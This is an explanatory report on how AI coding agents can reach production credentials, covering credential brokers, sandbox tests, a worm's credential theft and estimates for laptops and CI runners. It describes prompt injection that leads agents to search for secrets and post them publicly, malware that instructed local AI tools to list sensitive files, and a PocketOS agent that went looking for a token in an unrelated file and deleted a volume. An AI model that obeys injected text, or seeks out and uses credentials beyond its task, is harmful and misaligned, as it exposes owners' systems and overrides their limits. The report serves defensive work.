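GitHub offers keyless authentication for ordinary CI jobs but wants agents to have no secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the difference. All the programs in a GitHub CI job normally trust one another, and any of them can read environment variables and configuration files that contain credentials. GitHub considers this useful for scripts that behave predictably. An agent, however, decides what to do after reading web pages, bug reports and code that strangers may have written. If the model follows instructions hidden in this material (prompt injection), the agent can search files and logs for credentials and post what it finds in a public comment.

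*Agent Authenticator* describes a case in which a crafted title on a proposed code change made several agents running in CI jobs leak the repository's secrets through the code-hosting site. Teaching models to ignore such instructions helps only when they do ignore them. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences for coding agents rely on the model's judgement.

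Credentials also spread on machines that exist only to run agents. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. On 11 March 2026, another agent, with remote access to all nine machines, searched their shell profiles, command histories, configuration files and `.env` files. It found problems on three of them:

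- One machine's shell profile exported 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and credentials for AWS's model service. The configuration file that held all of that agent's credentials was readable by every account on the machine.
- A second machine had a configuration file with the same fault, and access tokens in a `.env` file.
- A third had an AWS key in its shell profile and several scattered `.env` files.

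The company fixed the four most serious findings the same day, but the `.env` findings were still open when Maiti wrote. The other six machines had no finding above low severity.

Probably all nine agents could read some live credential, not just the three the audit flagged. The audit looked for credentials stored in the wrong place or with loose file permissions. OpenClaw, the agents' framework, keeps credentials in configuration files, and the company's fix was to make those files readable only by their owner. This keeps out other accounts but not an agent running under the owner's account. Maiti does not record which credentials could change a live system. The auditing agent had the widest access because it could log in to every machine.

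### How a broker handles a request

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype broker that handles a request in six stages:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker identifies the calling process from the operating system's records, so the agent cannot claim to be another program.
2. The agent asks for permission to use a credential, which it knows only by a label such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`. It states the action it wants, for example sending data to one address at one web service.
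3. The broker compares this with its policy, then grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. If the broker grants it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, and sends the handle with the details of its request.
5. The broker checks that the handle has not expired, that the agent has not exceeded its quota and that the message is not a repeat. It also checks the destination, size and format of the request. Only then does it add the credential and send the request.
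6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply before the agent sees it, and records what happened.

For SSH logins, the broker runs the remote command itself. If it only signed login requests, as SSH key agents on developers' machines do, the AI agent could open a session and run any command. The broker accepts only commands that fit an approved template, and it verifies the server's identity before running them.

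Other designs differ mainly in where they put the broker. Maiti's broker runs in a second container beside the agent, and the agent sends its requests to a local address. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent writes a placeholder where the credential belongs, and a gateway on another machine replaces it with the credential after authorising the call. GitHub divides the broker's work between a proxy that holds the key for the language model and a gateway that holds the credentials for connected tools. It lists both, along with a firewall, as trusted, privileged containers.

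A broker achieves little if the agent can find another copy of the credential. *aiAuthZ* ranks three precautions against bypassing the gateway. The weakest is a program that checks whether the agent still has its own shell, file or web tools besides the gateway. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. The strongest is to keep credentials only on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't find them.

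Removing every copy is hard, even in GitHub's own design. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other files from the machine, so GitHub lets the agent read the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could still read a credential in a folder that nobody thought to cover. On a laptop, an agent normally runs under its user's account. If the broker's stored credentials belong to the same account, the agent may also be able to read them directly, so the broker should run under a different account or on another machine.

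### What tests of brokers have found

Researchers at Corvic AI tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026 and reported the results in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They wrote down the result they expected from each probe, then ran scripts inside the sandbox where an agent's code would run. One experiment connected the sandbox to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic-data service.

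The scripts searched 20 environment variables and 12 common credential paths and found no credentials. They also tried the metadata addresses from which programs on AWS and Google Cloud machines can get credentials, and both requests timed out after six seconds. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it carried none. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, so the sandbox did have network access. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

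The connection to FRED failed, however, because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expected it as a request parameter. Nothing leaked, but an agent could not have fetched the data.

This is good evidence that one sandbox, in one configuration, held no credentials in the usual places. It can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers chose the probes themselves and ran them once. They did not test redirects or a compromised destination. They also searched with fixed scripts, so the results are weak evidence of what a persistent agent might find.

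Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the credential directly. They used scripted prompts to tell the agent to do a legitimate task, reveal the credential, or make a request outside the permitted scope. The published confidence intervals imply about 100 trials for each combination of system and prompt type.

| Outcome | Both direct systems | CapSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
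| Leaked the key, HTTP | 100% | 0% |
| Leaked the key, SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Used the credential outside its scope, HTTP and SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Completed the legitimate task, HTTP and SSH | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal did better only on leaks over HTTP, and that result follows almost directly from its design, since an agent cannot reveal a key it never had. The experiment provides no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse, because no misuse occurred in the direct systems. None of the scenarios included a harmful request within the permitted scope, the kind that would matter most in an accident.

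The broker added very little delay. Over 500 measured requests of each type, the median time rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds for HTTP and from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds for SSH. Real requests would take longer with or without a broker, because the tests used local servers, no live model and SSH connections that were already open. Maiti puts a model's response time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so a delay this small would be unnoticeable. He reports no measurements for his own credential proxy, which the company was still planning to move to.

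### What each side objects to in the other

Supporters of narrow credentials object that a broker carries out any harmful request its policy allows. If PocketOS's agent had sent its deletion request through a broker that permitted every operation, the broker would have added the token and the volume would have been deleted just as quickly. The Corvic researchers acknowledge this limit. Scoring risks out of 25, they judged that their vault cuts the risk of code discovering a credential from 20 to 4, but cuts the risk from a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are the vault maker's own opinions, but the difference between the two reductions follows from how a broker works.

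A broker's policy can be stricter than any credential the service offers. Crane wanted a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes. A broker could have held the unrestricted token and passed on only requests about domains. Some APIs receive every operation at the same web address, so the broker has to inspect each request's content as well as its destination.

GitHub adds another check because an agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless or offensive posts. While it runs, the agent can only propose changes. After it stops, separate programs enforce limits, such as at most three proposed code changes per run, and remove unwanted content before anything takes effect. This process works better for comments and code changes, which can wait, than for urgent repairs to a live server.

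Brokers also have drawbacks. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, and Jin and colleagues expect existing SSH workflows to need changes. Keeping many credentials in one place also makes that place a valuable target. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets it stored for users' applications, and advised affected users to replace their keys.

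The objection to temporary credentials is that they still work until they expire. The shortest session AWS offers is 15 minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. An agent under an attacker's control can also send the credential elsewhere before it expires, or request another if its job allows that.

For preventing accidents, both approaches depend on how narrowly the permitted actions are defined. Hiding the credential behind a broker makes a particular harm less likely only if the broker's policy blocks it. A temporary credential makes the harm less likely between sessions, but during a session the role has to forbid the harmful action. The approaches differ more for theft. A thief who controls the agent can copy a temporary credential and use it until it expires. With a broker, the thief has no credential to copy but can still send requests through the broker.

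Owners can combine the two approaches. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats how to store a credential, how long it lasts and how an agent obtains it as separate decisions. A broker could obtain a temporary credential for a narrow role and use it for approved requests. The agent would have no credential to copy, and one stolen from the broker would soon expire. On AWS, the broker would have to sign each request, because adding a key is not enough.

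If a service issues only permanent keys, a broker may be the only way to keep them from the agent. Such keys are common among agents' tools. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services. Of those servers, 53% relied on permanent keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

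The paper argues that no existing mechanism fixes all four faults, and proposes one that might. A separate program would hold a different key for each service in secure hardware, where nobody could copy it. The user would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and would approve each risky action, from a phone if necessary. Services would issue short-lived tokens that work only with the agent's key. Nobody has built the full system. It would depend on people reading each approval request carefully, and the paper leaves it to future studies to test whether they would.

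## What is known about developer machines

How much either remedy can help depends on how many machines can reach production credentials today. The best public evidence for developer machines comes from two credential-theft campaigns in 2025, whose malware posted what it found on public web pages. A company that sells credential scanners has also published a few figures from customers' laptops.

### The Shai-Hulud 2 sample

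Shai-Hulud 2 is a worm that spread in November 2025 through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It infected 754 packages in about three days, according to GitGuardian. On a machine that installed one of them, it worked as follows:

1. A script ran before the package itself was installed.
2. The script copied the machine's environment variables. In about two-thirds of runs, it also searched the machine's files with TruffleHog, an open-source credential scanner.
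3. It looked for a GitHub token and used it to create a public repository, where it uploaded what it had found.
4. If the machine had no GitHub token, the script searched GitHub for an earlier victim's repository, took that victim's token and published with it.

GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of these repositories. TruffleHog had reported about 339,000 distinct secrets, but many were false alarms, including a large number from one of the worm's own components. GitGuardian rescanned with its own detector and found 33,185 distinct secrets, which occurred 294,842 times. When it tested them, 3,760 (about 11%) still worked.

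GitGuardian later published a histogram of secrets per machine for 6,943 machines. Adding up its bars gives these shares:

| Secrets counted on the machine | Machines | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer | 3,869 | 56% |
| More than 10 | 3,074 | 44% |
| More than 20 | 2,034 | 29% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 6% |

The PDF edition of GitGuardian's report gives the share of machines with more than 10 secrets as about 30%. This doesn't match the histogram, and 30% is probably the share with more than 20. The histogram's lowest bar covers 0 to 10 secrets, so it doesn't show how many machines had none.

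The histogram probably counts copies of the same secret separately. Even if every machine held the minimum for its bar, the total would be 125,750 secrets, nearly four times the 33,185 distinct ones. So some secrets must be counted more than once, either within a machine or across several. Repeats across machines alone could explain the gap if each secret were on about four machines on average, which is possible for build servers that share a configuration.

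But the copies explanation also fits a separate analysis by the security firm Entro. If the bars count all 294,842 occurrences, the 405 machines with the most secrets must hold between 49% and 71% of them. Entro found that the top 5% of repositories held 57% of the exposed credentials, according to a summary by NHIMG, a site about the credentials that software uses.

Counting copies overstates how many credentials the machines held. Each distinct secret occurred about nine times on average, so a machine with 11 entries may have held only one or two different credentials. GitGuardian's report says the copies of each live secret were on the same machine, in places such as shell profiles and tool caches. GitGuardian's earlier article mentions only "different locations", and adds that the worm spread copies of GitHub tokens across many repositories.

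### Why the valid secrets do not give a share of machines

There were 54% as many valid secrets (3,760) as machines (6,943), but the share of machines with a live credential may be different. It would be lower if the secrets were clustered on a few machines and higher if several machines shared the same secret.

The true share is probably higher, because GitGuardian tested the secrets after the theft and thinks that owners had already revoked or replaced many of them. Cabra's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* describes one set of environment variables in which Entro found 18 secrets. Three days after the attack became public, the owner had revoked some of them, but a key to a Google Cloud service account still worked. An agent running on that machine before the attack might have been able to use any of the 18.

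A late test also misses most short-lived credentials. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) counted up to 400,000 distinct secrets in TruffleHog's raw results. TruffleHog had verified about 2.5% of them, or roughly 10,000. More than half of the verified secrets were short-lived signed tokens, and only 25 of those tokens still worked on 1 December. The other verified secrets number somewhat under 5,000, reasonably close to GitGuardian's 3,760. The 11% therefore mainly measures long-lived credentials. Counting every credential that was live during the theft might have doubled the number, although many of the short-lived tokens probably came from build servers.

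The worm used stolen GitHub tokens to create repositories, and each repository contains the token used to create it. That token may belong to an earlier victim, so counting the repositories that contain a valid token would attribute credentials to machines that never held them. GitHub tokens made up 1,071 of the 3,760 valid secrets (28%), so this error could be large.

The worm also missed credentials. It skipped the file search in about a third of runs, and the part meant to collect secrets from cloud accounts almost never returned anything. Wiz traced the second problem to what looks like a programming error. The code queried AWS, Google Cloud and Azure together, and a failure at any of them discarded the results from all three, so a developer signed in only to AWS would have contributed nothing from that account. The sample does include cloud keys stored in files or environment variables,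 but it leaves out most of the secrets that an agent could fetch from cloud accounts using the developer's sign-in.

GitGuardian's test also can't distinguish production credentials from other secrets. It shows that a service accepted a secret, but the secret may give access only to a test system or allow only harmless requests. GitGuardian uses risk models to class about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact, including tokens for test environments. The other 90% are not necessarily all production credentials, since a token can be valuable to a thief without giving access to a live system.

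### How many of the machines belonged to developers

GitGuardian reports that 59% of the machines in its sample were CI runners, so at most 41% were developers' machines. Wiz estimates that 23% of infections were on developer machines. GitGuardian counted machines, while Wiz worked from about 24,000 files of environment variables, only half of them unique, and guessed each machine's type from the variables.

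A build server that installs the same package several times a day can publish several nearly identical files. If each runner appeared about 2.3 times as often as each developer machine, GitGuardian's 41% would become Wiz's 23%. That much repetition is plausible, so the two figures may not conflict. They are harder to reconcile with GitGuardian's first article, which put GitHub's runners at about 20% of machines. That would make GitHub's share a third of all runners, whereas Wiz found GitHub far ahead of every other CI service. GitGuardian may have used a narrower test for runners in its first article.

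The histogram is nearly useless for laptops because it doesn't break the machines down by type. Suppose 41% of the machines, or about 2,850, belonged to developers. The 3,074 machines with more than 10 secrets could all be runners, or they could include every developer machine, so the share of developer machines with more than 10 secrets could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The machines weren't a random sample of runners or laptops. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for more than 60% of infections, so the sample comes largely from organisations that use those tools. Cabra traced the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, of which 647 were technology companies. Machines in the same organisation often share credentials and reflect the same work habits, so these 6,943 machines provide much less information than 6,943 independent ones would.

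### An earlier theft from developers' laptops

A smaller attack in August 2025, known as s1ngularity, hit mainly developers. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, and 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, according to GitGuardian (2025). IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that Wiz found Linux on 87% of the machines in the November attack. Developers' laptops often run macOS and build servers mostly run Linux, so the August sample better represents developers' machines.

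GitGuardian found at least one secret in 1,079 (80%) of the 1,346 repositories that the August malware created. These repositories held 2,349 distinct secrets, and about half still worked when GitGuardian tested them within a day or so, compared with 11% in November. Quicker testing may explain part of the difference, as may the high proportion of GitHub credentials, many of which were created by Nx's own connection to GitHub.

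The 80% figure overstates how common credentials are, because the malware published its findings through the victim's own GitHub account, so a machine with no GitHub login could not appear in the sample. Wiz's *s1ngularity* counted over a thousand valid GitHub tokens but only dozens of valid cloud credentials and npm tokens.

These counts suggest that access to GitHub was common and that access to a cloud account through a stored key was much less common. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, and each credential came from a different repository, between 2% and 7% of the 1,346 repositories held one. This estimate is rough because Wiz did not necessarily examine the same repositories as GitGuardian. It probably also understates cloud access, because the malware concentrated on GitHub, npm and SSH keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets, and GitGuardian's list of the malware's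 targets does not include the files where cloud tools store their logins.

A GitHub token can still lead to production access, because the private repositories it can read may contain working credentials. The day after the theft, the attackers used stolen tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. Anyone with one of those tokens, including a coding agent on the developer's laptop, could have read the repositories it gave access to without making them public.

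The malware also instructed AI agents on the infected systems to list files of interest. A third of these systems had at least one command-line AI tool installed, and GitGuardian found the requested list on 95 of 366 systems with such a tool. Wiz, which may have seen more of the data, counted hundreds of successes. Some models refused because the request looked like credential theft. A refusal makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't change which files the agent can open.

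### Scans of working laptops

GitGuardian has also scanned developer laptops that were not known to have been attacked, and found an average of 150 secrets per laptop. The scans were part of an early-access programme for a product it launched in 2026. It has not published how many laptops it scanned, how it chose them or what the median was. Some laptops held thousands of secrets, so a typical one may have held far fewer than 150. For example, if one laptop in 50 held 2,000 secrets, those laptops alone would account for 40 of the 150.

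The average is still about three and a half times the 42 occurrences per machine in the Shai-Hulud 2 sample. Laptops accumulate credentials for years, while many runners last for a single job. A scanner built for laptops also looks in more places than the worm did. GitGuardian calls the worm's counts very conservative, partly because the worm did not reach the folders where coding agents store their memory.

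Salivio quotes GitGuardian's chief executive, Fourrier, as saying that private keys made up 38% of the distinct secrets and that another 22% were credentials for cloud accounts, identity providers and secret-management systems. On a laptop with 150 distinct secrets, that would be 57 private keys and 33 of these other credentials, which are the most likely to give direct access to a production system.

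The private keys are hard to interpret. Many are presumably SSH keys, for which GitGuardian has no automatic test. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian compared a million publicly leaked private keys with records of website certificates. Only 4.5% matched a trusted certificate. The rest could be anything from a working server login to a sample key in a software test. Leaked keys may also differ from the keys on laptops, so the 4.5% can't serve as a validity rate for the 57.

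GitGuardian has described its finding about AI tools in three ways. Salivio quotes Fourrier as saying that 40% of secrets were in AI directories or logs. GitGuardian's launch article says that about 40% of "high and critical" secrets were in AI tool directories and log files. A later GitGuardian article says that "agentic credentials" make up more than 40% of the secrets on developers' machines.

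These are different claims, because if only the serious secrets were concentrated there, the share of all secrets could be much lower. A secret in an agent's log may also be a copy of one the developer already kept elsewhere, in which case the log adds another place to find it without extending what the agent can reach. All three versions suggest that an agent can come across credentials in its own records, which are among the easiest files for it to open.

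The earlier estimate that a laptop with 150 secrets has a reach of about 41% rests on the only published count of working production credentials, which is seven among about 2,000 secrets on one telecoms company's laptop. GitGuardian classed 10 of those secrets as critical. Even if the 2,000 secrets were independent draws from the same pool as everyone else's, a count as small as seven would give the estimate a 95% range of about 19% to 66%.

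The real uncertainty is wider, partly because GitGuardian chose which laptop to publicise. The number of working production credentials also probably depends more on a developer's job than on how many old files the laptop holds. Someone responsible for seven live systems might have seven working keys whether the laptop contains 150 secrets or 2,000, while a colleague who never deploys might have none. The 41% therefore illustrates how the formula works and is not an estimate for laptops in general.

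### Credentials for the agents' own tools

An agent usually needs credentials of its own. The least worrying is its login to the model provider, which normally gives no access to the user's production systems. Claude Code stores that login in the operating system's protected keyring, according to GitGuardian, though some other agents write theirs to ordinary files.

An MCP server, which connects an AI application to an outside tool, generally has to log in to the service it connects to. The security firm Trail of Bits found in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that most servers took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often loaded from the AI application's configuration file. The official servers for GitLab and the database system PostgreSQL worked this way. Datadog Security Labs found that some newer versions of Shai-Hulud's code search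 for such configuration files.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53% of open-source MCP servers rely on permanent keys or personal access tokens. About 88% of the servers needed a credential. Of those that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which an agent's commands may inherit.

Skverer's team had a language model read each project's introductory page and did not examine the servers' code. The model could not tell what type of credential was involved for 26.4% of servers. The plausible share of servers in the sample that used permanent keys therefore runs from 53%, if none of the unclear cases did, to 79%, if all of them did. Skverer acknowledges that some of the unclear cases may have needed no credential.

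The share of servers also differs from the share of developers, because Skverer counted a server with ten users the same as one with ten thousand. Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, collected data from nearly 10,000 developer environments for *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* and reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. If each of those developers had exactly one, chosen at random from Skverer's sample, about 27% of all developers would have a permanent key for an MCP server. With three each, the figure would be about 46%.

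Those percentages cover permanent keys of any kind, including the many that only permit web searches. Unlike most keys in old files, the keys for agents' tools were set up for an agent to use. They are therefore more likely to still work, and the tools can use them on the agent's behalf even if the agent can't read them.

### A range for reach on developer machines

No published survey seems to report what share of developer machines hold at least one live production credential, though existing tools could produce such a survey. Ray (2026), in *Dev Machine Guard Now Inventories Where Developer Credentials Live*, describes a product from the security firm StepSecurity that counts how many of a company's machines hold credentials from each of 13 sources, such as AWS, Docker and SSH. According to Ray, credentials are normally stored unencrypted because most developer tools have to log in without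 prompting the user.

StepSecurity's product does not test whether a credential works. According to StepSecurity's *Credentials*, it also does not check expiry dates or recognise the same credential on two machines. It does not search environment variables, browsers or password managers. StepSecurity has not published totals across its customers. 1Password's *Create a developer secrets discovery report for your company* describes a similar but narrower tool, which searches only for unencrypted SSH keys and secrets in `.env` files.

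The nearest thing to a survey of developer machines is Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026), which analysed 18.7 million logs from malware that steals saved logins from ordinary computers. The share containing credentials for a company's central sign-in service rose from about 6% in January 2024 to nearly 14% in November 2025. Many of these computers presumably belonged to people who have never worked on a production system, so the share among professional developers is likely to be higher. But a saved login is not always valid, and the account may have no rights in production.

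Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell security products, including Flare, Entro, Snyk and Wiz. GitGuardian, StepSecurity and 1Password sell ways to find credentials on laptops. Astrix, where Skverer works, sells short-lived credentials for agents, and it released a free tool for protecting MCP keys along with its results. These companies have more reason to publish an alarming average than a reassuring one. That doesn't make the figures false, and some of the companies have corrected inflated numbers. GitGuardian threw out most of the secrets that the worm's scanner reported, and Wiz complained that others were using the unverified ones to spread fear. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* also points out that detecting a credential does not show that it was live.

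Based on the August theft, about 5% seems a reasonable lower end for long-lived credentials. Between 2% and 7% of the repositories held a valid cloud credential or npm token. Some of these would not have given access to production, but the count leaves out database passwords, server logins and most of the cloud tools' own files.

An upper end can come from the laptop scans. Take a laptop with 33 credentials for cloud, identity and secret-management systems, and assume that 11% of them work, as in the Shai-Hulud 2 sample. The result then depends on how many of the working ones open production:

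| Share of working credentials that open production | Chance that one credential does | Chance that at least one of 33 does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 31% |
| One in two | 5.7% | 85% |

The calculation combines an average from one group of machines with a validity rate from another and treats the credentials as independent. Working credentials probably cluster on the laptops of people who deploy, which would lower both results. But the 11% is probably too low for laptops whose owners have had no reason to revoke anything, and the calculation leaves out the private keys. An upper end of 85% is therefore high but possible.

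Access to any live production credential, including short-lived tokens, must be at least as common as access to a permanent one. Wiz's figures suggest that short-lived tokens could double the number of live credentials. If the extra credentials were independent of the others and just as likely to open production, doubling would raise an estimate of 5% to about 10% and an estimate of 85% to about 98%. The increase on real laptops is probably smaller, because a developer who signs in to production with temporary tokens often has a permanent key for it too.

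A defensible range for the probability that a professional developer's machine holds a long-lived production credential is therefore about 5% to 85%. For any live production credential, the range is about 10% to 98%. The machines of developers who deploy to production or repair it are probably near the top of both ranges, and those of developers who only write code that others deploy are probably nearer the bottom. Most of each range lies above 30%, the level at which Bridges and colleagues round a probability up to 100%. A company that wants to use a lower value for its developers' laptops would have to search them for credentials.

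## What is known about CI runners, cloud shells and agent containers

Unlike laptops, CI runners, cloud shells and new containers start almost empty, and most of what an agent can reach there depends on how someone configured them. This makes them easier for an owner to check than a laptop, often by reading a single file. There are few published figures on this access, though, and the best ones count organisations or files rather than agents in operation.

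### What a CI job receives

A job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, can receive four things:

1. A copy of the repository, including any credentials that someone has written into its files.
2. A job token, which GitHub creates for that job and which works on that one repository. According to GitHub, it expires when the job ends, after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines or 24 hours on a customer's.
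3. The secrets that its workflow names. A workflow is the file that defines one or more jobs, and GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a job can read a stored secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it. An owner can store a secret once and share it among many of an organisation's repositories.
4. In some jobs, a cloud identity, meaning permission to request the identity tokens used in keyless authentication.

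The job token often has more permissions than the job needs. *Granite* (2025) points out that GitHub sets the token's permissions for a whole workflow or job, so every step can use permissions that only one of them needs. If a workflow lists no permissions, the token gets the repository's default, which can include write access to most of the repository's functions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of a sample of about 380 ordinary workflows listed none. The study treats all of these as having full write access, which overstates their access because many owners set the default to read-only.

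A job token may count as a production credential even though it can't open a database. If a company automatically deploys whatever reaches its main branch, and the token can write to that branch, an agent can change the live system by changing the code. Because the token is short-lived, counting it affects the probability that an agent can reach any live credential, but not the probability that it can reach a long-lived one.

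Secrets are easier to confine than the token because a workflow can pass a secret to one step without putting it in the other steps' environment variables. However, the step that signs a job in to a cloud typically leaves the resulting credential in place, so an agent that runs later in the same job can use it.

### How many CI jobs run agents, and with what permissions

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow files of about 196,000 active public GitHub repositories for signs of 12 named agents. About 3% of the repositories had set up an agent in a workflow at some point, and 2.3% still had one in early October 2026. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had set one up. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separately collected 13,392 agent workflows from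 10,792 repositories.

Most of these agents do work that needs no production credential. Ogenrwot and colleagues inferred the purpose of 9,265 current workflows and classed 38.4% as reviewing code, 34.4% as triage (sorting incoming bug reports and requests), and 5.7% as writing code. A reviewing agent needs a key for its language model and permission to post comments. The CI job it runs in may have access to other credentials, particularly if someone added the agent to an existing workflow with another purpose.

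Workflow files often don't list the token's permissions. Of the workflows that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% list token permissions. The other 81% use the repository's default, so an owner who wants to know what an agent can do there has to look up that setting.

Setups with and without built-in isolation have both become more common among new agent workflows. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share that used GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub designed to keep secrets away from the agent, rose from 0.4% to 26.6%, and the share that called an agent's command-line program directly rose from 7.3% to 27.6%. An agent called directly runs like any other command in the job and isn't separated from the other steps unless the owner adds isolation.

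The dataset describes what workflow files declare, not what happened when they ran. It also covers only public repositories, while most companies keep the code for their live systems in private ones. Ogenrwot and colleagues don't report how many agent jobs receive a cloud key or may request a cloud identity, but they published the text of every workflow version, so other researchers could count these jobs in public repositories.

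### How CI jobs sign in to the cloud

The most useful figures on cloud credentials in CI come from *State of Cloud Security* (2026) by the monitoring company Datadog, which studied how its customers' GitHub Actions jobs signed in to the three largest clouds. The table gives the share of organisations in each group.

| Cloud | Only keyless | Both kinds | Only long-lived | Any long-lived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
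| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% | 46% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% | 78% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% | 95% |

On AWS, the share of organisations using only keyless authentication rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Even there, nearly half still have at least one job that uses a permanent key.

Datadog analysed cloud activity logs, keeping only successful requests from IP addresses that GitHub Actions is known to use. On AWS, it classed an organisation as using keyless authentication if a job had used a GitHub identity token to assume a role, and as using long-lived credentials if a request carried a user's permanent access key. On Google Cloud it looked for service account keys, and on Azure for sign-ins with a stored secret or certificate.

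This method improves on scanning files because it counts only credentials that had just worked, but it can't distinguish production accounts from test accounts. The address filter also leaves out most runners on companies' own machines, which connect from the companies' own addresses. Datadog's customers may also manage their clouds more carefully than companies that don't pay for monitoring.

The share of organisations that use permanent keys can be very different from the share of jobs that use them. Suppose an organisation runs 200 jobs that sign in to AWS, and only one, a nightly backup, still uses a permanent key. That organisation is among the 46%, but an agent placed at random in one of those jobs would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding the key.

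If every organisation ran the same number of cloud jobs and each job used one kind of credential, the table would imply that between 24% and 46% of AWS jobs use a long-lived credential. The low end counts jobs at the 24% of organisations that have only long-lived credentials, and the high end adds all jobs at the 22% that have both kinds. The same calculation gives 65% to 78% on Google Cloud and 43% to 95% on Azure. Organisations differ greatly in size, so the true shares could fall outside these ranges. For example, if large organisations switched to keyless authentication first, the share of jobs using long-lived credentials would be lower than the table suggests.

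All of these percentages refer to jobs that sign in to a cloud. Many CI jobs only compile code or run tests and never sign in to anything.

An agent running in a keyless deployment job can still reach production, because the job needs a live credential while it deploys. The owner can limit this access by running the agent in a separate job that has no permission to request an identity.

### How one token can lead to others

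Datadog counted only cloud credentials, but two companies that the Shai-Hulud 2 worm hit in November 2025 lost control of other kinds. One was PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product. Crandell (2026), in *Graph the Planet*, reconstructs the sequence from PostHog's own account:

1. A workflow ran code from a change that an outsider had proposed, which exposed the environment variables on the runner.
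2. These included a personal access token for one of PostHog's bots. The bot could write to repositories across the whole organisation.
3. The attacker used that token to get further credentials, including one for publishing packages on npm.
4. The attacker then published infected versions of PostHog's packages.

According to ilert, the incident affected PostHog's JavaScript packages for about five hours.

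The third step was possible because, as GitHub warns, any user with write access to a repository can also read all the secrets configured for it. Limiting each job to the secrets its workflow names therefore offers little protection if one of those secrets is a token with broad write access. A job token would have done less damage, because it works on one repository and expires with the job, while the bot's token covered the organisation and worked until someone revoked it.

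An agent in that job could have reached the npm credential as well as the bot's token. A thief who gets one credential will look for the next, so the risk of theft depends on every credential in the chain. An agent is less likely to misuse a second credential by accident, because it would have to fetch it first. But this can't be ruled out, since the PocketOS agent did go looking for a token in an unrelated file.

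In the second case, an agent would have needed only one step. Postman's *Root Cause Analysis* describes an automated build that installed infected packages while it had access to an npm token. The token could publish a number of Postman's packages, 17 of which lacked a setting that would have blocked publishing by token. The worm released three infected versions of each within about 15 minutes. Postman revoked the token three and a half hours after the build began.

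An organisation could be among Datadog's 54% because it uses only keyless authentication on AWS, and still have tokens like these on its runners. The figures for long-lived cloud credentials therefore underestimate how common long-lived production credentials of all kinds are.

### What a cloud shell is signed in to

The cloud shells of the three largest providers all act as the user who opened them, but they differ in what that user must approve and in what remains afterwards:

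| Cloud shell | Approval before tools can act as the user | When the session ends | Files kept for next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS CloudShell | None by default | After inactivity or a long run | Up to 1 GB per region in a standard shell |
| Google Cloud Shell | A prompt when a tool first needs credentials | When the user restarts the machine or closes the browser | The home folder, except in ephemeral mode |
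| Azure Cloud Shell | None | After 20 minutes without interactive activity | The home folder, if the user attaches storage |

AWS CloudShell gives the session the user's AWS console credentials as soon as it starts, according to AWS. Azure Cloud Shell also signs the user in automatically, and Microsoft has set up authentication for outside tools such as Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Of the three, only Google's Cloud Shell has an approval prompt, which is described in *Authorize with Cloud Shell*. The approval lasts for the session, so a user who clicks "Authorize" to let a tool list files also lets it delete them, if the user's account has permission to.

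Agents are already available in some cloud shells. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Shell Terminal*, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, needs no additional setup in Cloud Shell. AWS CloudShell offers chat and suggestions from the Amazon Q assistant.

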